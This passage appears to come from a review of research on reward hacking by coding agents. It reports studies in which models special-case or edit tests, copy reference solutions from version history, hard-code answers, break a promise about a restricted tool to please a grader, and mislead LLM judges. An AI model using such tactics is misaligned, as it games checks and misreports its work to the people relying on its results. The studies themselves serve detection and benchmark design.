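These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strict one described above. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to hand a flawed task back to a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

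In November 2026, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench version on three newer Claude models:

| Model | Passed, one-off | Passed, conflicting | Passed, all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

In every violation, the model fitted its code to the altered test, for example by adding a special case for that input. A single special case cannot satisfy two contradictory tests, which explains the zeros. Adding a sentence that forbade special cases reduced Sonnet 5.5's violations from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 violations in the main experiment. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52.

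Impossible tasks test what an agent does when honest work cannot succeed, so they don't measure how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheating in passing runs on standard benchmarks. Its LLM judges counted a violation only if the record showed a specific trick, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect on the grade. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, counting a task as violated if any of the model's passing runs on it was a violation.

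| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In many of the study's violations, the model found the reference solution in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues treat the violation rates as descriptive because access to that history and to the network differed between models. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, which removes that task from the comparison. This effect explains little of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 66.7% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

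Held-out tests would catch almost none of this copying, because a copied reference solution is correct. The score overstates the model's ability, but the user gets a working program.

Deliberate cheating made little difference to the scores in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks. Fourteen current models made 2,912 attempts with most network access switched off. The researchers scored any attempt zero if a deliberate exploit reached the graded result. Only eight scores changed, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

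### Held-out tests compared with judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways of detecting reward hacking on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The agents worked in a folder with the problem, the test cases and the script that runs them, and could edit any of these. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests (up to ten), checked whether agents had edited or deleted the test files, and asked LLM judges to read the finished programs. Humans then reviewed the flagged cases.

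Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI produced 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, such as programs with hard-coded answers. Three used a heuristic that does not solve the whole problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three heuristic programs, all from Claude Code, were wrong but passed even the hidden tests because the test cases had too little variety. Some agents hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results would not have flagged those programs.

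Checking for edited files was even less informative. It found one case in which Gemini changed the test script, though the submitted program was correct, and five in which Gemini deleted the script after its program had passed the tests.

The judges did better. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 caught all the confirmed cases and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to a good judge. However, the judge comparison included only 12 confirmed cases. The reviewers also looked mainly at programs that some method had flagged, so the figures probably leave out any hack that every method missed.

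The conclusion may not apply to programs like those in SpecBench. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample of the original suite, so they are good at exposing memorized answers but miss the same kinds of errors as the visible tests. SpecBench's hidden tests check combinations that its visible tests leave out. EvilGenie's programs are also short enough for a judge to follow. In *ImpossibleBench*, judges detected 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code spans many files. In one case, the task was to stop using an outdated database setting. After a test failed, the agent changed its code to prefer the outdated setting and called this backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. A judge that would easily spot a 2,900-line table of answers might not notice that the grouping code in a 30,000-line database never receives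 the joined columns.

### Searching for wrong programs that pass

A benchmark builder can search for weak tests before an agent finds them. DafnyCert did this for formal specifications by looking for a second program that still verified. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applies a similar idea to tests. Claude Sonnet 4 writes patches that are meant to be wrong but pass, and the project's own test runner runs the tests on them. If none passes, the model gets the failure logs and tries again, for up to three rounds.

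The tests accepted such a patch in 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench. Nine of the 14 were found in the first round. In a second collection, R2E-Gym, one attempt per task succeeded on 4 of 16 usable tasks. Stronger attackers might find more. But an attempt counted as a success whenever the patch passed, so the claim that the patch is wrong rests largely on the model having followed its instructions. The SWE-bench sample also covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

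Rajan then compared how 134 published model submissions scored on the two groups of tasks. After adjusting for human difficulty ratings, the submissions scored 14 points higher on tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch. This fits the idea that weak tests inflate scores, but the evidence is weaker than the narrow published interval of 12 to 16 points suggests. All the submissions attempted the same 14 weak and 35 robust tasks. With so few tasks, the difference for one submission can have a margin of error of about 30 points. Adding more submissions does not remove the uncertainty about the tasks, because if the 14 weak tasks happen to be easier in a way the ratings missed, every submission would score higher on them.

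Repairing the tests was error-prone. Rajan had a language model write new tests to reject the wrong patches and checked each test against the reference solution. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the reference solution. One asserted that `escape()` turns HTML codes into characters, when it does the opposite. Before this check was added, an LLM judge had declared 10 of 11 weak tasks repaired, but six of the eight approvals that were rechecked relied on faulty tests. With the check and repeated attempts, the system repaired 9 of the 11 tasks.

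*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes new tests for each program after seeing its code. An agent lists the requirements in the prompt, looks for one that the program may violate, and writes a test for it. The system keeps the test only if the reference solution passes. A second agent then decides from the prompt alone whether the test is fair. Across five benchmarks, 1,545 of the 4,487 programs that had passed the existing tests (34.4%) failed at least one new test, which lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

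The failures included omissions and exploits. A GPT-5.5 program for assigning values to a slice of a list failed when the list was assigned to itself in reverse order. In another task, a test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another, and a Gemini 3.1 Pro program passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable. A fixed test suite would be unlikely to anticipate this exploit.

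Tailoring tests to each solution makes the search thorough but also makes the 34.4% figure harder to interpret. The reference solution passes every new test by construction, but a second solution by a competent human might well fail some if tests were tailored to it too. Auditing a few such solutions would show how much of the figure reflects ordinary imperfection.

### Models that follow the grader

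The studies above examine finished programs for cheating. Training on test results might also change a model's goal, but this is hard to tell from behaviour, because a model whose goal is to do the task and one whose goal is to get a good grade act the same way whenever the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They take two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compute

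grader gap = rate(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − rate(users want f, grader wants the opposite),

where "rate" is how often the code has feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents need to describe both parties, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. As the run progressed, the model increasingly favored the grader over users and developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little.

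The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports figures for an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
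| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version kept its promise far more often when they wanted it broken than when they wanted it kept.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

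These results do not show that released models behave this way, because they come mainly from one training run of an older model, before any safety training. The honesty figures compare only two points in that run. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model might reward hack by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader, while a reward-seeking model might write excellent code as long as it believes the grader can tell good code from bad.

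If developers use hidden tests of feature combinations as a training reward, a model may learn to build well-integrated programs, or it may learn to guess what hidden tests usually check. Either would narrow the measured gap, but only the first would help with requirements that nobody tests.

### What held-out tests cost

A hidden test is fair only if its expected answer follows from the specification. In one EvilGenie problem, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is correct, but for one input the checker accepts only (20250126, 1). A hidden test like this would fail nearly every correct program. When such a test is visible, it encourages agents to hard-code answers. Codex did so in four of the nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests, but in only 0.7% of the others. Requirements that a prompt only implies are harder to judge. In one task that Yao and colleagues examined,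 the prompt required output to a named file but didn't mention names that contain a colon. They recommend rewording the prompt in such cases and do not count the failure against the program.

Hidden tests and reference solutions also have to stay hidden, and that is becoming harder. When *ProgramBench* gave models internet access, judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models. Most of the flags were for looking up the original source code, even though the prompt forbade cheating. Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used sometimes failed because the agent could get the same information another way. Giving a score after each submission can also leak information. The reward-seeking paper cites an evaluation by the research organization METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed details of the hidden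 tests.

Hiding every test would be safer, but the agent would lose useful feedback. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but lowered success on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored that success and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased them.

Hidden tests become a less reliable measure of quality once someone uses them to choose between programs. Suppose that an agent writes 20 versions of the SQL database, and each would pass half of all possible hidden tests. If passes are independent, the best of the 20 on a suite of only 11 tests will score about 77% on average, purely by luck. With 299 tests, the number in the C compiler task, the best would score about 55%. A developer who picks the top scorer needs a separate set of tests to find out how good it is.

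The same happens more slowly when a team fixes whatever the hidden tests reveal, or when developers select models by their scores on the same benchmark for years. Yao and colleagues avoid this by writing new tests for each round of solutions. Because a full audit of every program is expensive, their cheaper version audits a random sample and runs the resulting tests on all the other solutions to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the failures for 15.4% of the cost.
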